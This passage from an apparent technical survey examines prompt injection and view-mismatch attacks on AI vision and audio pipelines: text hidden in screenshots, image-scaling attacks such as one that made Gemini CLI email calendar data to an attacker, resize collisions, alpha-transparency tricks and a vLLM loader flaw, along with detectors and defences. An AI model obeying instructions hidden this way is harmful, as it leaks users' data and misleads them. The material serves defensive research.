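A detector can also examine the screenshot without OCR. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained a small model on pairs of web pages that differed only in whether they contained an injection. On 9,175 test pairs, the model wrongly flagged 6.1% of clean screenshots and missed about 7% of attacks, as inferred from its accuracy. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, given only a detection prompt, flagged 28% of clean screenshots and missed about 17% of attacks. GPT-5.4 nano raised few false alarms but missed about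 75% of attacks.

The trained detector had an advantage because its training and test pages came from the same collection. Its false-positive rate is low, but if errors are independent, an agent that visits 20 clean pages still has a 72% chance of at least one false alarm.

Comparing the output of two OCR programs is better for catching misread amounts than injections, because both programs will read a visible command correctly. None of these studies measured the method, but the earlier invoice example gives a rough idea of its value. If each program misreads 60 amounts in 10,000 and their errors are independent, they will disagree on about 120 invoices that someone must then check. Both would misread the same invoice less than once in 10,000. But the errors may not be independent, since a crease that causes one program to misread an amount may well do the same to the other. If the programs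 made the same mistake on a third of those 60 invoices, 20 wrong payments would still go through.

Labelling recognised text as untrusted is easy, but its results are inconsistent. Cao and colleagues found that a warning in the system prompt had no significant overall effect and made results worse for some combinations of model and website. Liu and colleagues told every model to treat the document as untrusted, but Qwen still obeyed 41.8% of the commands in OCR text. Labelling worked better against printed signs. In *Hijacking Robots with a Piece of Paper*, Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026) tested 20 written attacks on sorting robots and found a defensive prompt 75% to 100% effective, depending on the model.

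Labels can also fail against an attacker who combines text with an image. Chen and colleagues tested their *Repeat-After-Me* method on a simulated version of OpenClaw, an agent that can read a public chat channel. Its prompts mark outside messages as untrusted and tell the agent not to follow instructions in them. Text alone never succeeded against GPT-5.5, but a message and an image together succeeded 90% of the time. The message imitated the end of the untrusted section, so what followed seemed to come from the agent's owner.

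Blanking out all text before the model received the image stopped every attack in the robot study. The timing matters because a vision model spreads the text's content across its encoding of the page. When Liu and colleagues blocked Qwen's access to the part of the encoded image that contained the command, it still added the marker 47% of the time, compared with 53% without the block. Blocking the command in a text document reduced the rate from 91% to zero.

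Some text in a scene is there to help. In a demonstration with a robot arm, *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026) put a handwritten wet-paint warning next to a toy. GPT-4o ignored the warning and planned to pick up the toy. In another scene, it stopped work because of words in a nearby artwork. Blanking out all text would have kept the robot from acting on the words in the artwork, but it would also have hidden the warning. On an invoice, it would remove everything a clerk needs.

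## Image resizing

Pipelines shrink most large images before the model receives them. Shrinking can reveal text that was unreadable at full size or erase a mark that was clearly visible. In both cases the file is a valid image, so it passes format checks.

### How a resizer computes a pixel

Each pixel of the smaller image is a weighted sum of pixels in the original. For one row,

y_j = Σ_i w_ji x_i

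where x_i is the brightness of source pixel i, y_j is the brightness of output pixel j, and the weights for each output pixel add up to 1. Software usually works along the rows first and then down the columns, once for each colour. Resizing methods differ in the weights they use, and a source pixel with a weight of zero has no effect on that output pixel.

For each output pixel, nearest-neighbour resizing gives one source pixel a weight of 1 and all the others zero. A fourfold reduction in width and height therefore keeps one pixel from each four-by-four block. Shrinking the surveyor's roof photograph from 4,000 by 3,000 pixels to 1,000 by 750 uses only 750,000 of its 12 million pixels, so anyone who controls those pixels can choose the entire small image.

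The change is faint at full size. Suppose the resizer keeps one pixel in 16, and an attacker writes a word on a white background by blackening only the pixels it will keep. A person's eye blends each black pixel with its 15 white neighbours, so the letters have an average brightness of 239 against a background of 255. In the small image, the letters are solid black. A tenfold reduction keeps one pixel in 100, so the letters are even fainter at full size, with an average brightness of 252.

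This is a deliberate use of aliasing, in which fine detail reappears as a coarse pattern. Suppose the rows of tiles on the roof repeat every five pixels and the resizer keeps every fourth pixel. Each kept pixel falls one pixel earlier in the pattern than the last, so the pattern takes five kept pixels, or 20 source pixels, to repeat. The small photograph therefore shows a quarter as many rows of tiles. By the Nyquist–Shannon sampling theorem, keeping every fourth pixel can correctly reproduce only patterns that repeat over at least eight pixels.

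The table compares four common methods in their basic forms.

| Method | How it sets an output pixel | Source pixels used, fourfold reduction | Source pixels used, eightfold reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | Copies one pixel | 1 of 16 | 1 of 64 |
| Bilinear | Weights the nearest 2 × 2 by distance | 4 of 16 | 4 of 64 |
| Bicubic | Weights the nearest 4 × 4 along a curve | 16 of 16 | 16 of 64 |
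| Area averaging | Averages the whole block equally | 16 of 16 | 64 of 64 |

Bicubic resizing uses all 16 pixels in a fourfold reduction but weights them very unequally. In OpenCV, a widely used image library, the four central pixels each have a weight of about 0.35, and the 12 around them have weights between −0.06 and 0.01. An attacker can therefore concentrate on the central four.

Anti-aliasing widens the bilinear or bicubic window in proportion to the reduction, so it covers every source pixel. Some libraries do this by default and others don't, so two programs that both offer "bicubic" resizing can produce different images from the same file.

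### Sheep, wolves and the cause

Xiao, Chen and colleagues introduced the image-scaling attack in *Seeing Is Not Believing* (2019). *Exploring an Attack on Image Scaling Algorithms* (Bentham's Gaze, 2021) describes their example, a picture of sheep that turns into a wolf when software shrinks it. The image classifiers of the time accepted only small pictures of a fixed size (*Decamouflage*, 2020), so almost every photograph was resized first.

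An attacker adds a small change Δ to a source image S to get the attack image A = S + Δ. *Backdooring and Poisoning Neural Networks with Image-Scaling Attacks* (2020) gives two conditions for success: A must look like S, and the shrunken A must look like the attacker's target T. Neither condition involves the model, and according to *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning* (2023), the attacker needs to know only the resizing method and the output size. One attack image can therefore work on every model that uses the same resizer, so replacing the model while keeping the resizer doesn't help.

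*Adversarial Preprocessing* (Quiring, Klein and colleagues, 2020) traces the cause to the way resizing combines convolution, which blends neighbouring pixels, with downsampling, which keeps only some of the blended results. If the blending window is narrower than the distance between kept results, some pixels have no influence on the output. The attacker leaves those pixels unchanged, so the picture still looks like sheep. The paper's main defence is a resizing method that uses every pixel, such as area averaging. To turn a white output pixel black, an attacker would then have to blacken all 16 pixels in the block, which anyone could see. The paper also proposes rebuilding the most influential pixels from their neighbours before resizing.

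### The Trail of Bits study

Many newer models no longer need one fixed image size, but the software around them may still shrink large uploads. In August 2025 the security company Trail of Bits published attacks in which shrinking an image revealed written instructions, and it later presented the work at Black Hat Europe. The attacks worked on Gemini CLI (Google's assistant for the command line), Gemini's website and API, Vertex AI Studio (a Google tool for developers), Google Assistant on an Android phone, and Genspark, an AI agent from another company.

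The researchers first had to find out how each product resized images. They uploaded test pictures such as checkerboards, concentric circles and slanted edges, which different resizers distort in different ways. The resulting blurring, false patterns and colour errors were usually enough to identify both the method and the library. They could then choose an image they had prepared for that resizer. Their tool for making such images, Anamorpher, is open source.

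In the main demonstration, a user gave Gemini CLI a picture that looked harmless. The program displayed no preview, so the user couldn't see the instruction that appeared in the reduced copy. The model followed the instruction and emailed data from the user's Google Calendar to the attacker. It did this through Zapier, a service that lets software act in a person's other accounts. The researchers had connected Zapier to Gemini CLI using the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to give models tools.

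The email went out without the user's approval because a setting called "trust" was on. According to Gemini CLI's documentation, this setting skips every confirmation for a server's tools and is off by default. Zapier's default configuration for Gemini CLI, which Trail of Bits used, turned it on, so a user who followed Zapier's set-up could lose the protection without choosing to. With the setting off, the model would still have received the instruction from the image, but the user could have refused the email.

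Vertex AI Studio's preview showed the original image instead of the downscaled one that the model received. This may be worse than no preview, because it gives users a reason to think they have checked the input.

The attack worked on real products in demonstrations in 2025, but Trail of Bits gave no success rates. Neither its account nor SecurityWeek's *AI Systems Vulnerable to Prompt Injection via Image Scaling Attack* includes a response from Google or Genspark. Later changes to the software concern tools and settings. The Hacker News (2026) reports that Google fixed a flaw in Gemini CLI, rated 10 out of 10 for severity, that let an outsider load malicious settings and run commands on the user's computer. That fix did not address how the program shrinks images. Zapier now has users add its server with a command and then log in. If that command leaves "trust" at its default, Gemini CLI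 will ask before each action.

### Tests with success rates

*Chameleon* (Zeeshan and Satti, 2025) tests a version of the attack that adjusts the image after each answer from the target model. It reports a success rate of 84.5% across several reduction factors, compared with 32.1% for images that are not adjusted. An attacker who can send only one image could not adjust it this way.

In the most recent large test, *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents* (Zhao, Ji and colleagues, 2026), an image generator built words out of the light and dark areas of foliage, fabric or reptile scales. At full size the texture distracts from the letters, and shrinking the image removes the texture. The researchers made 300 such images and showed them to four commercial models, both at the original 512 by 512 pixels and after shrinking. They counted a success when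 a model, asked what text it could see, missed the words at full size but reported them in the small version.

| Size after shrinking | Reduction | Average attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 64 × 64 | 8 times | 58.75% |
| 128 × 128 | 4 times | 17.68% |
| 224 × 224 | 2.3 times | 6.85% |
| 336 × 336 | 1.5 times | 5.60% |

At 64 pixels, the rates ranged from 54.33% for Gemini-3-Flash to 62.67% for Qwen3.5-Plus, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4o in between. Few services would shrink a photograph to 64 pixels, so the lower rows are closer to ordinary use. But every image started at 512 pixels, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the final size from that of the reduction. Shrinking a 4,000-pixel photograph to 500 pixels is an eightfold reduction, the same as shrinking a 512-pixel image to 64.

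The rates also measure only what models reported. People may have been able to read some of the words at full size, and Zhao and colleagues don't claim that people couldn't see the text.

The models rarely acted on the hidden instructions, even when they detected them. When the researchers put the images on web pages, Gemini-3-Flash detected the hidden instruction in 67.67% of cases but took a related action in only 4.00%, compared with 2.33% for baseline images. Those rates equal 12 and seven actions per 300 cases. GPT-4o acted in 3.67% of cases, compared with 1.67% for its baseline. These low averages are consistent with Trail of Bits' success in the calendar demonstration, which needed only one prepared image to work against one configuration.

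### Different images, identical numbers

Resizing can also remove detail from the model view. Suppose a program halves a row of pixels by averaging them in pairs. The pair (100, 100), an even grey, becomes 100, and so does (120, 80), a light pixel beside a darker one. Nobody can tell from the 100 which pair it came from, because 201 pairs of whole numbers, from (0, 200) to (200, 0), have the same average.

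Cakiroglu and colleagues built a program called AliasForge that looks for such cancelling differences in the resizers of real models. For averaging in pairs, any multiple of (1, −1) cancels, and the example above uses (20, −20). Bicubic resizing takes more work. When it halves an image with anti-aliasing, each output pixel depends on eight source pixels in a row, with these weights in units of 1/256:

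−3, −9, 29, 111, 111, 29, −9, −3

The pattern (1, −3, 3, −1), placed at the right columns, cancels in every window it touches. For example, it contributes −3 + 27 + 87 − 111 = 0 when it lines up with the first four weights, and 29 − 333 + 333 − 29 = 0 when it lines up with the middle four.

The researchers multiplied the pattern by 20, which changed no pixel by more than 60 brightness levels, and repeated it to draw a visible mark. Each pair had one image with two marks and one with three, so the correct count was different for each image. After resizing, the two images were identical bit for bit. This worked for all 45 pairs built for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, LLaVA-1.5-7B and VisualPRM-8B, three small open models. None of the 147 control attempts, such as patterns that don't cancel or images that the software doesn't shrink, produced a match.

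A model receives the same input for both images in a pair, so its average accuracy on the two cannot exceed one half. Thinking for longer, examining the marked region again, taking a vote among ten attempts or sending the same file again doesn't help, because the input stays the same.

Taking a new crop from the original file can improve accuracy, because it changes the pixel values the model receives. Cakiroglu and colleagues tested this on 80 pairs. Accuracy improved on 13, stayed the same on 60 and fell on 7. They always cropped the centre of the image, regardless of the question, so a crop aimed at the marks relevant to the question might do better.

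AliasForge then examined 20 configurations, each a released model's bicubic resizer with a particular input and output size. It could construct matching pairs for 17 and proved that its method could not do so for the other three. The 17 all shrink images by a whole-number factor (2, 3, 4 or 6), and the other three by 1.5 or 2.5. Cancelling patterns exist at those ratios too, but they require pixel changes that are too large. At 1.5, the largest change would have to be at least 28 billion brightness levels, and a pixel has only 256.

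Those three configurations may still be unsafe, because the result covers only patterns that cancel exactly on any background. Two particular images can also become identical when the resizer rounds its output. The findings may also overstate the risk, since four of the 20 configurations used sizes that differ from the software's defaults, and their results don't apply to the software as most people run it.

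Exact matches probably rarely occur by accident. None of the 200 benchmark images the researchers examined had a size that gives a whole-number reduction. After they resized the images to fit, they could build matching pairs with strong marks on 48, and the marks were clearly legible on eight. An attacker can choose a suitable size, but JPEG compression before resizing may break the match. More often, resizing reduces a detail such as a cracked tile to a slight change in brightness, which a better model might still detect.

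### Working out a hidden pipeline

Companies don't always publish how they prepare images, but outsiders can work out much of it. Hu, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026) did so in *Steal the Patch Size* using only a model's ordinary answers. They showed models a six-by-six grid of coloured squares and asked for the grid's size.

Vision models divide an image into small square patches before encoding it. If the edges of the coloured squares in a grid fall exactly between patches, each patch contains a single flat colour and no edges, and the model often miscounts the grid even though a person can count it at a glance. As the researchers made the squares larger, accuracy dropped at regular intervals equal to the width of a patch, which was 14 pixels for Claude 3.7 and Claude 4.5 and 16 for GPT-4.1-mini. Stream's figure of 28 pixels per token for Claude is twice 14, which would fit if the model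 combines four patches into each token.

GPT-4o had no regular drops, which suggested that it first resized every image to one fixed size. To find that size, the researchers put the grids in the corner of larger black canvases. On a canvas L pixels wide, the drops should occur at intervals of

T = P × L / S

where P is the patch width and S is the fixed size. With a 448-pixel canvas, the interval was 14 pixels, so S/P = 448/14 = 32. This fits a size of 448 with 14-pixel patches, but also 512 with 16-pixel patches.

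To choose between the candidate sizes, Hu and colleagues resized images to each one before sending them. A copy already at the right size should get the same answer as the original more often, since the service has no reason to resize it again. In 320 cases, the 512-pixel copy matched the original answer and the 448-pixel copy didn't, while the reverse happened in 109. The 512-pixel copies also beat the two other candidates. They concluded that GPT-4o used a 512-pixel image size and 16-pixel patches.

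The full measurement took about 48,000 queries per configuration, but the researchers estimate that a smaller run costing $10 to $50 would reveal the same pattern. The method can fail if a service chooses crops based on the image's content or varies the size at random.

Knowing the pipeline made another attack somewhat stronger. The attack changed photographs by at most 8 of 255 brightness levels to make a model name the wrong object. Without information about the target's preprocessing, it succeeded 78.5% of the time on GPT-4o and 13.5% on Claude 3.7. Preparing the images for GPT-4o's pipeline raised the success rate on GPT-4o to 86.5% and lowered it on Claude to 4.5%. An attacker could use such an image to mislead one service while another describes it correctly. Keeping the preprocessing secret gave GPT-4o little protection, since most attacks succeeded without that information.

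### Defences

Area averaging and anti-aliasing work well against the attack that turned sheep into a wolf, because they leave no unused pixels around the influential ones. They do little against words made of broad light and dark areas, which survive any averaging that keeps the picture recognisable. In a separate test on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Zhao and colleagues found that attacks succeeded 68% of the time without a defence and 67% with area averaging. Slightly blurring the image, compressing it as a JPEG or replacing pixels with the median of their neighbours left the rate between 67% and 69%.

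Area averaging also fails to prevent AliasForge's identical pairs. Averaging (120, 80), for example, erases the difference completely. At whole-number reductions, area averaging is the same as the "box" filter in the image library Pillow, and Cakiroglu and colleagues found matching pairs for that filter at every ratio they could reconstruct exactly. With Lanczos, a more elaborate filter, their construction was impossible at low ratios but possible at sixfold and eightfold reductions. Any reduction produces fewer numbers than it receives, so some differences between images must disappear, and the choice of filter only affects which ones.

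Trail of Bits recommends limiting the dimensions of uploads so that the service doesn't have to shrink them. Resizing can't reveal new words or remove a mark if the image passes through unchanged. However, users have to shrink large images themselves. A service with a limit of 2,576 pixels would reject the 4,000-pixel roof photograph, so the clerk would have to shrink it on their own computer, where they could check the result before sending it.

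A size limit doesn't help if the pipeline still makes a reduced copy for another purpose. Some pipelines cut a large picture into detailed tiles and add a thumbnail of the whole. An attacker can reveal an instruction to the model through either the tiles or the thumbnail, but hiding a mark requires removing it from both, which AliasForge did for VisualPRM-8B.

A service that has to shrink an image can show the user the reduced version, as Trail of Bits also advises, including in command-line programs. The preview has to contain the same pixels that the model receives, because a browser that makes its own thumbnail may use another resizing method, and the hidden words may not appear in it. A text filter that examines the original upload can also miss an instruction that appears only in the reduced copy. The safest arrangement is to shrink the image once and give that copy to the user, the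 filters and the model.

Previews make added words easier to notice than missing details. The clerk would probably notice an instruction written across the roof, but would have to compare the preview with the original to notice that a third mark was missing. Nobody looks at a preview when an agent collects images on its own, so Trail of Bits emphasises requiring confirmation before sensitive tool calls more than it emphasises previews.

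Software can make some of these comparisons. *Backdooring and Poisoning Neural Networks with Image-Scaling Attacks* describes an early detector that shrinks an image, enlarges it again and compares the result with the original. An ordinary photograph becomes blurred, while the image of sheep becomes an image of a wolf. The method would probably miss the images by Zhao and colleagues, because their broad shapes look much the same after resizing.

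Zhao and colleagues built ScaleGuard, a detector for those images. It looks for text in the full-size picture and in nine smaller versions, made at three sizes with three resizing methods, and rejects the image if text missing at full size appears consistently in the smaller versions. On 70 attack images, ScaleGuard reduced the attack success rate from 61.4% to 24.3%. After the researchers retrained their image generator on examples that had evaded the detector, the rate was 42.5% without ScaleGuard and 15.0% with it.

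ScaleGuard rejected none of the 70 clean images in the main test, but with a sample that small, its false-positive rate could still be as high as about 4%. The success rates depend heavily on how strictly the researchers judged whether a model had read the text. In the main test, a stricter rule lowered the success rate from 15.7% to 5.7%. The detector also processes ten versions of every image, and Zhao and colleagues didn't measure how much time that adds.

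## Transparency, orientation and animated images

Besides the colour of each pixel, an image file can specify how opaque the pixel is, which way up the picture goes and when to show each frame of an animation. Image viewers follow these instructions, but a pipeline may ignore them. The model then receives a different picture from the one a person sees, even if the image is not resized.

### How viewers draw transparent pixels

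The alpha channel gives each pixel an opacity from 0 (fully transparent) to 1 (fully opaque). To draw the pixel, a viewer mixes its stored colour with whatever lies behind it. This step is alpha compositing:

seen colour = alpha × stored colour + (1 − alpha) × background

A pixel with a stored grey of 0.5 (where 0 is black and 1 is white) and an alpha of 0 looks white on a white background and black on a black one. Software that drops the alpha channel gives the model the stored 0.5, which appears on neither background.

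*AlphaDog*, a February 2025 paper by Xia and Chen, lists the backgrounds of common image viewers. The table shows how a pixel with a stored grey of 0.4 and an alpha of 0.5 appears in some of these viewers.

| Software | Background | Resulting brightness |
|---|---|---|
| Chrome, Safari or Firefox | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| Preview on a Mac | 0.59 | 0.49 |
| Photos on Windows 10 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| A viewer with a black background | 0.00 | 0.20 |
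| Software that drops alpha | none | 0.40 |

The colour stored in a fully transparent pixel never shows, so it can have any value. This was a problem for *AlphaAnything* (2026), a method for generating transparent images, because its training needed a definite colour for every pixel. The software therefore spread the visible object's colours into the transparent areas.

Harmless files can therefore cause a view mismatch too. Suppose the surveyor sends a roof plan drawn in black lines on a transparent background, and the transparent pixels also store black as their colour. In a browser, the clerk sees black lines on white. If the pipeline drops alpha, the model receives a solid black rectangle.

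Some graphics software stores each colour already multiplied by its alpha. Dropping alpha from such an image has the same effect as compositing it on black, and fully transparent pixels keep no colour. PNG, the most common format for transparent images, stores the original colours, so the colours of transparent pixels stay in the file.

### Two pictures in one file

An attacker can choose one picture for people and another for software that drops alpha. If the model should receive a brightness of 0.4 and a person viewing the image on a white page should see 0.7, the formula gives an alpha of 0.5. A program repeats this calculation for every pixel. Xia and Chen's program took about 13 milliseconds per image on a basic laptop, without querying the target model. This method also takes less knowledge than an image-scaling attack, because the attacker only has to assume that the pipeline drops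 alpha and guess the colour of the viewer's background.

The formula also limits the attack. Mixing a pixel with white can only lighten it, so on a white page the hidden picture must be at least as dark as the visible one at every pixel. Each pixel has a single alpha value for red, green and blue, so a stored grey always looks grey on a white, grey or black background. The attack therefore works only on greyscale pictures, such as X-rays, or on grey regions of colour pictures, such as the number on some speed-limit signs.

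The hidden picture may also show through on a background it wasn't designed for, because pixels that match on one background can differ on another. For example, a pixel with a stored grey of 0.4 and an alpha of ½ has a brightness of 0.7 on white, and so does a pixel with a stored grey of 0.1 and an alpha of ⅓. In Preview on a Mac, their brightnesses are 0.49 and 0.43, and on black they are 0.20 and 0.03. These differences reveal the outline of the hidden picture. Xia and Chen reduced this effect by making the hidden picture very dark, but found no solution for cases where someone views the file on both white and black.

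The idea is slightly older than AlphaDog. In *Transparency Attacks*, McKee and Noever (2024) listed 16 systems that recognised only the hidden picture, including ChatGPT with GPT-4 Vision and the image generator Midjourney. They also found that the images needed manual tuning and had to suit a light or dark display.

The next month, Noever and McKee (2024) followed up with *Exploiting Alpha Transparency in Language and Vision-Based AI Systems*, which used the method for prompt injection. A person saw a portrait of Thomas Edison, but the stored colours contained text telling the model to ignore the portrait and tell a joke about a Tesla car. GPT-4 Vision told the joke. In another demonstration, it described a falling share price although the visible chart showed a rise. However, it refused a request for a program that secretly records keystrokes. These were single demonstrations, so they give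 no attack success rates.

### What AlphaDog's 100% means

Xia and Chen made 6,500 attack images and examined 80 open-source image-recognition systems and 20 commercial services from around the start of 2024. Ninety-eight of the 100 discarded the alpha (transparency) channel. OpenCV does so by default, and programmers using other libraries usually kept only the three colour channels. ChatGPT read a 20 mph sign as 75, and Amazon's Rekognition identified a photograph of Joe Biden as Barack Obama with 99.9% confidence.

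The paper reports an attack success rate of 100%. Once the software drops the alpha channel, the model receives an ordinary, undistorted picture of whatever the attacker chose. No classifier recognises every ordinary picture, so the figure presumably means that each system answered as it would have for the hidden picture alone. The rate depends on how the software loads files, so a more capable model behind the same loader would be just as vulnerable.

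The two remaining systems did not drop alpha. Xia and Chen identify them as Google's Bard chatbot, which added a black background, and the Google Cloud Vision API, which added a white one. The test in which identical images fooled every system covered only the other 98. The researchers made 500 separate images for systems that add a background, but in that part of the paper they name the targets as Bard and Gemini.

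The attack can show a person and a model different pictures only if they receive the image on different backgrounds. Someone who opened a file in a browser with a white background could therefore have seen a different picture from the one Bard received. Cloud Vision also used a white background, so it would have received the same picture as that person. Xia and Chen list the attack as workable against a white-background model only when the viewer and thumbnail use grey or black, but all the thumbnail programs they surveyed used white. The attack might still make Cloud Vision report the chosen object, but a person would probably notice that object in the thumbnail.

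The evidence that people don't notice the hidden picture is weaker than the evidence about software. Twenty participants, recruited around a university campus, all identified the visible picture and reported nothing odd, but with a sample that small, as many as one person in seven could still notice. For grey backgrounds, Xia and Chen relied instead on a calculation, which showed that the mean squared difference from the intended picture stayed below 0.08. That limit permits a typical difference of 28% of the brightness range. It also doesn't distinguish a picture that is darker overall from one in which the hidden object shows through.

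### The histogram detector

Xia and Chen's detector relies on the attack's requirement that the hidden picture be darker than the visible one. It discards the alpha channel to recover the hidden picture, then composites the file on 256 backgrounds from black to white. It compares the histogram of each result, which counts the pixels at each brightness level, with that of the hidden picture. If the overlap falls below 5% for any background, the detector reports an attack. It made no mistakes on 1,000 attack images and 1,000 harmless PNG files from the web.

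That test was probably easy, since many PNG files on the web have no transparency. For those files, all 257 versions are identical and the histograms overlap completely. The surveyor's roof plan would be harder. If its black lines cover 3% of the page, the version without alpha is entirely black and the version on white is 97% white. The histograms then overlap by only 3%, so the detector reports an attack. This would be a false positive, but the warning would still be useful because the model would receive an entirely black image.

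Comparing whole-picture histograms could miss a small attack. If the altered sign covers 2% of a street photograph and the rest is opaque, the other 98% is the same in every version, so the comparison would show nothing unusual. Comparing small regions separately would help, but it would also cause more false alarms on icons and line drawings.

### Transparent video

*Can You Trust What You See?* (Yi, Zhou and colleagues, October 2025) extended the method to video under the name α-Cloak. α-Cloak needs a format that can store alpha, such as ProRes 4444, HEVC, WebM or animated PNG. Ordinary MP4, AVI and WMV files can't store alpha, so converting an upload to MP4 leaves only one version of each frame.

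Most of the video players examined, including VLC and QuickTime, use a black background, which reverses the requirement on brightness. On black, the formula reduces to alpha × stored colour, so the visible video must be darker than the hidden one. A pixel with a stored grey of 0.8 and an alpha of 0.25 has a brightness of 0.20 in VLC. In the iPhone's Photos app, which plays video on white, the same pixel has a brightness of 0.95.

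The researchers combined 20 driving videos into ten pairs and ran five object detectors on the combined videos: RetinaNet, Faster R-CNN and three versions of YOLO. They compared each detector's boxes with the labelled objects in 21 source videos. The hidden video was the closest match every time, hence the reported success rate of 100%. The boxes' average overlap score was 44% with the hidden video and 8% with the visible one.

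The paper's summary applies the 100% figure to every scenario, but the other results don't support this. Open-VCLIP, a model that matches videos to descriptions, processed 6,660 combined clips of human actions. It ranked the hidden action first in 71.6% of them and among its top five in 90.7%. It ranked the visible action first in only 0.06%, so the attack nearly always stopped the model from ranking the visible action first but often failed to put the hidden one in its place. The paper shows three examples for Gemini 2.0 Flash, too few to estimate a success rate.

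Gemini 2.0 Flash is an old model by late 2026, and there seem to be no published tests of AlphaDog or α-Cloak on its successors. Yi and colleagues' driving scenario is also limited to someone uploading a video to a vehicle's perception system through a cloud service. A roadside attacker couldn't use this method, because live video from a car's own camera normally has no alpha channel.

### Three faults in vLLM's image loader

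The pipeline can close this gap by compositing an image before the model receives it, without the retraining or architectural changes that Noever and McKee expected would be necessary. vLLM does this in a few lines of code, but for a long time it composited only one kind of transparent image.

NVD (2026) published its entry for the flaw, CVE-2026-12491, on 17 June 2026. The entry covers orientation, transparency and animation, and the flaw affects both vLLM and Red Hat's AI Inference Server. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3406* (2026) lists vLLM versions 0.11.0 to 0.23.0 as affected and gives a severity of 4.8 out of 10.

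The first fault was that vLLM ignored orientation tags. A phone held sideways usually saves the pixels in the order its sensor recorded them and adds a tag that specifies how to rotate the picture for display. If a photograph of house number 68 was stored upside down, the clerk would see 68 while the model received 89. A sender can also edit the tag to cause such a mismatch deliberately. vLLM already had a function for rotating images, but according to OSV only its test code seemed to use it.

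The second fault concerned transparency, which PNG can store in five ways. An image can have an alpha channel beside three colour channels (RGBA) or beside a single grey channel. It can also use a separate block called tRNS, which either assigns opacities to the colours in a palette or makes one colour or grey level transparent. Before the fix, vLLM composited only RGBA images. It returned RGB images unchanged and converted all other types without compositing them.

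Suppose an RGB file has black words on a white area, and its tRNS block makes black transparent. In a browser, the white page shows through the letters and the words disappear. vLLM ignored the block and gave the model black words on white. The effect is the same as in AlphaDog, but the file has no alpha channel, so a check for one would find nothing.

Red Hat's *CVE-2026-12491* (2026) makes the same comparison with AlphaDog and describes vLLM's treatment of RGBA images as correct. However, OSV lists greyscale images with an alpha channel among those that vLLM didn't composite. Xia and Chen describe their attack image as having one grey channel and one alpha channel. Judging by the code, vLLM would have stopped the attack if that image had been saved as RGBA, but not if it had kept its two channels.

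The same check existed in a second function, in vLLM's media-loading code, which let the operator choose the background colour but also composited only RGBA images. Fixing only one function would have left the other vulnerable, as happened when vLLM's developers fixed the web address check in one fetching function but not in another.

The third fault was that the image library loaded only the first frame of an animated PNG or GIF. If the first of 20 frames shows a harmless picture and the other 19 show an insult, a model that moderates posts receives only the harmless one. An animated PNG can also include a still picture for software that can't play animations. A browser that plays the animation may never display this picture, so the model could receive an image that people using the browser never see.

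By December 2026, vLLM's image code detected all five kinds of PNG transparency and applied orientation tags. If applying a tag causes an error, the software continues with the unrotated picture without warning the user or the model. The updated image module has no function for reading later frames of an animation.

A test suite could have caught the transparency fault earlier by saving one picture in all five forms and checking that the loader produced the same pixels each time. Outsiders can test a service in a similar way. Xia and Chen suggest uploading a fully transparent image whose stored colour is red and asking the model what colour it is. An answer of "red" indicates that the service drops alpha, while "white" or "black" indicates the background it adds. A tester should repeat this for each form of transparency, since the service may handle the others differently from RGBA.

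### Choosing a background

Any repair has to specify a background colour, but no single colour matches every viewer. White matches most browsers but not Preview or Photos on Windows 10. Yi and colleagues recommend compositing video on black to imitate ordinary players, but in their survey YouTube's player used grey and the iPhone's Photos app used white.

The wrong background colour can also erase legitimate content. A white company logo on a transparent background disappears when the pipeline composites it on white, though someone using a dark theme sees it clearly. vLLM therefore lets an operator replace its default white with another colour, such as black for an application with a dark theme. According to its guide, the setting affects only RGBA images.

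Compositing on white also does not protect people who use dark viewers, because a file can still show one greyscale picture on white and a darker one on black. Xia and Chen note that such a file could support fraud without any AI system. An attacker could get two parties to share one document that shows different content in each party's viewer.

A filter can deal with this uncertainty by checking the picture on both black and white. On any grey background, the contrast between two pixels is a weighted average of their contrast on black and on white. The earlier pair of pixels, for example, has a contrast of 0 on white, 0.17 on black and 0.07 in Preview. So nothing stands out more on grey than on whichever of black or white shows it better. Two versions are enough to search for hidden words or banned pictures, and the other 254 backgrounds in Xia and Chen's detector would not help with that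 search. Neither research team tested this method, and it doubles the processing for any filter that examines pixels.

Once the filter has approved the picture, the pipeline can composite it on the declared background and use the result as the canonical copy. That copy is opaque, so it looks the same in every viewer. If a white logo has vanished, the clerk can see this in a preview of the copy and ask for a different background. A preview of the original file wouldn't show the problem, because the browser would composite the picture on the page's colour instead.

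Compositing should come before resizing. Suppose an opaque black pixel lies beside a transparent one that stores white, and the pipeline halves the image by averaging. If it averages colour and alpha separately, the new pixel has a stored grey of 0.5 and an alpha of 0.5, which gives 0.25 on a black background. Both original pixels look black on that background, so the hidden white has changed the visible image. Compositing first gives the correct value of 0.

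The software should also apply the orientation tag before it removes a photograph's metadata. Many services delete metadata to protect privacy, since it can include a location or descriptive text. If they delete the orientation tag before rotating the pixels, later programs have no record of which way up the picture belongs.

A service that receives an animated image can refuse the file, process several frames as it would for a video, or use one frame and tell the user which one. Refusing is the simplest choice for an insurer that expects photographs of roofs. A social network that moderates animated posts has to examine the later frames too, because its users will see them.

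## Audio channels and speech

A recording often has several audio channels, such as left and right, but many models accept only one, so the pipeline has to combine them. This can silence a voice that a listener hears clearly, or add one that the listener's equipment never plays.

### From a recording to tokens

Suppose the surveyor sends the clerk a spoken commentary on the roof as a stereo file. The decoder produces two rows of samples, one for each audio channel, at perhaps 48,000 samples a second. The software then reduces the two rows to one, a step called downmixing. Many speech models expect 16,000 samples a second, so the software also resamples the recording, which leaves one sample for every three.

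If a recording is longer than the model can take at once, the software cuts it into windows. vLLM cuts at the quietest moment near the end of each window. In an example from its documentation, a 65-second recording becomes three pieces of at most 30 seconds. vLLM searches only the last second of each window in that example, so a word can still be cut in half if the speaker doesn't pause.

Some pipelines then run a speech recogniser and give the language model only the transcript, while others encode the sound directly. *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains that newer voice models encode sound directly because transcription adds delay and discards acoustic detail. *Any Channel Count, One Token Stream* (You, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes an encoder that produces 13 tokens per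 second of sound, so a ten-minute commentary takes up 7,800 tokens.

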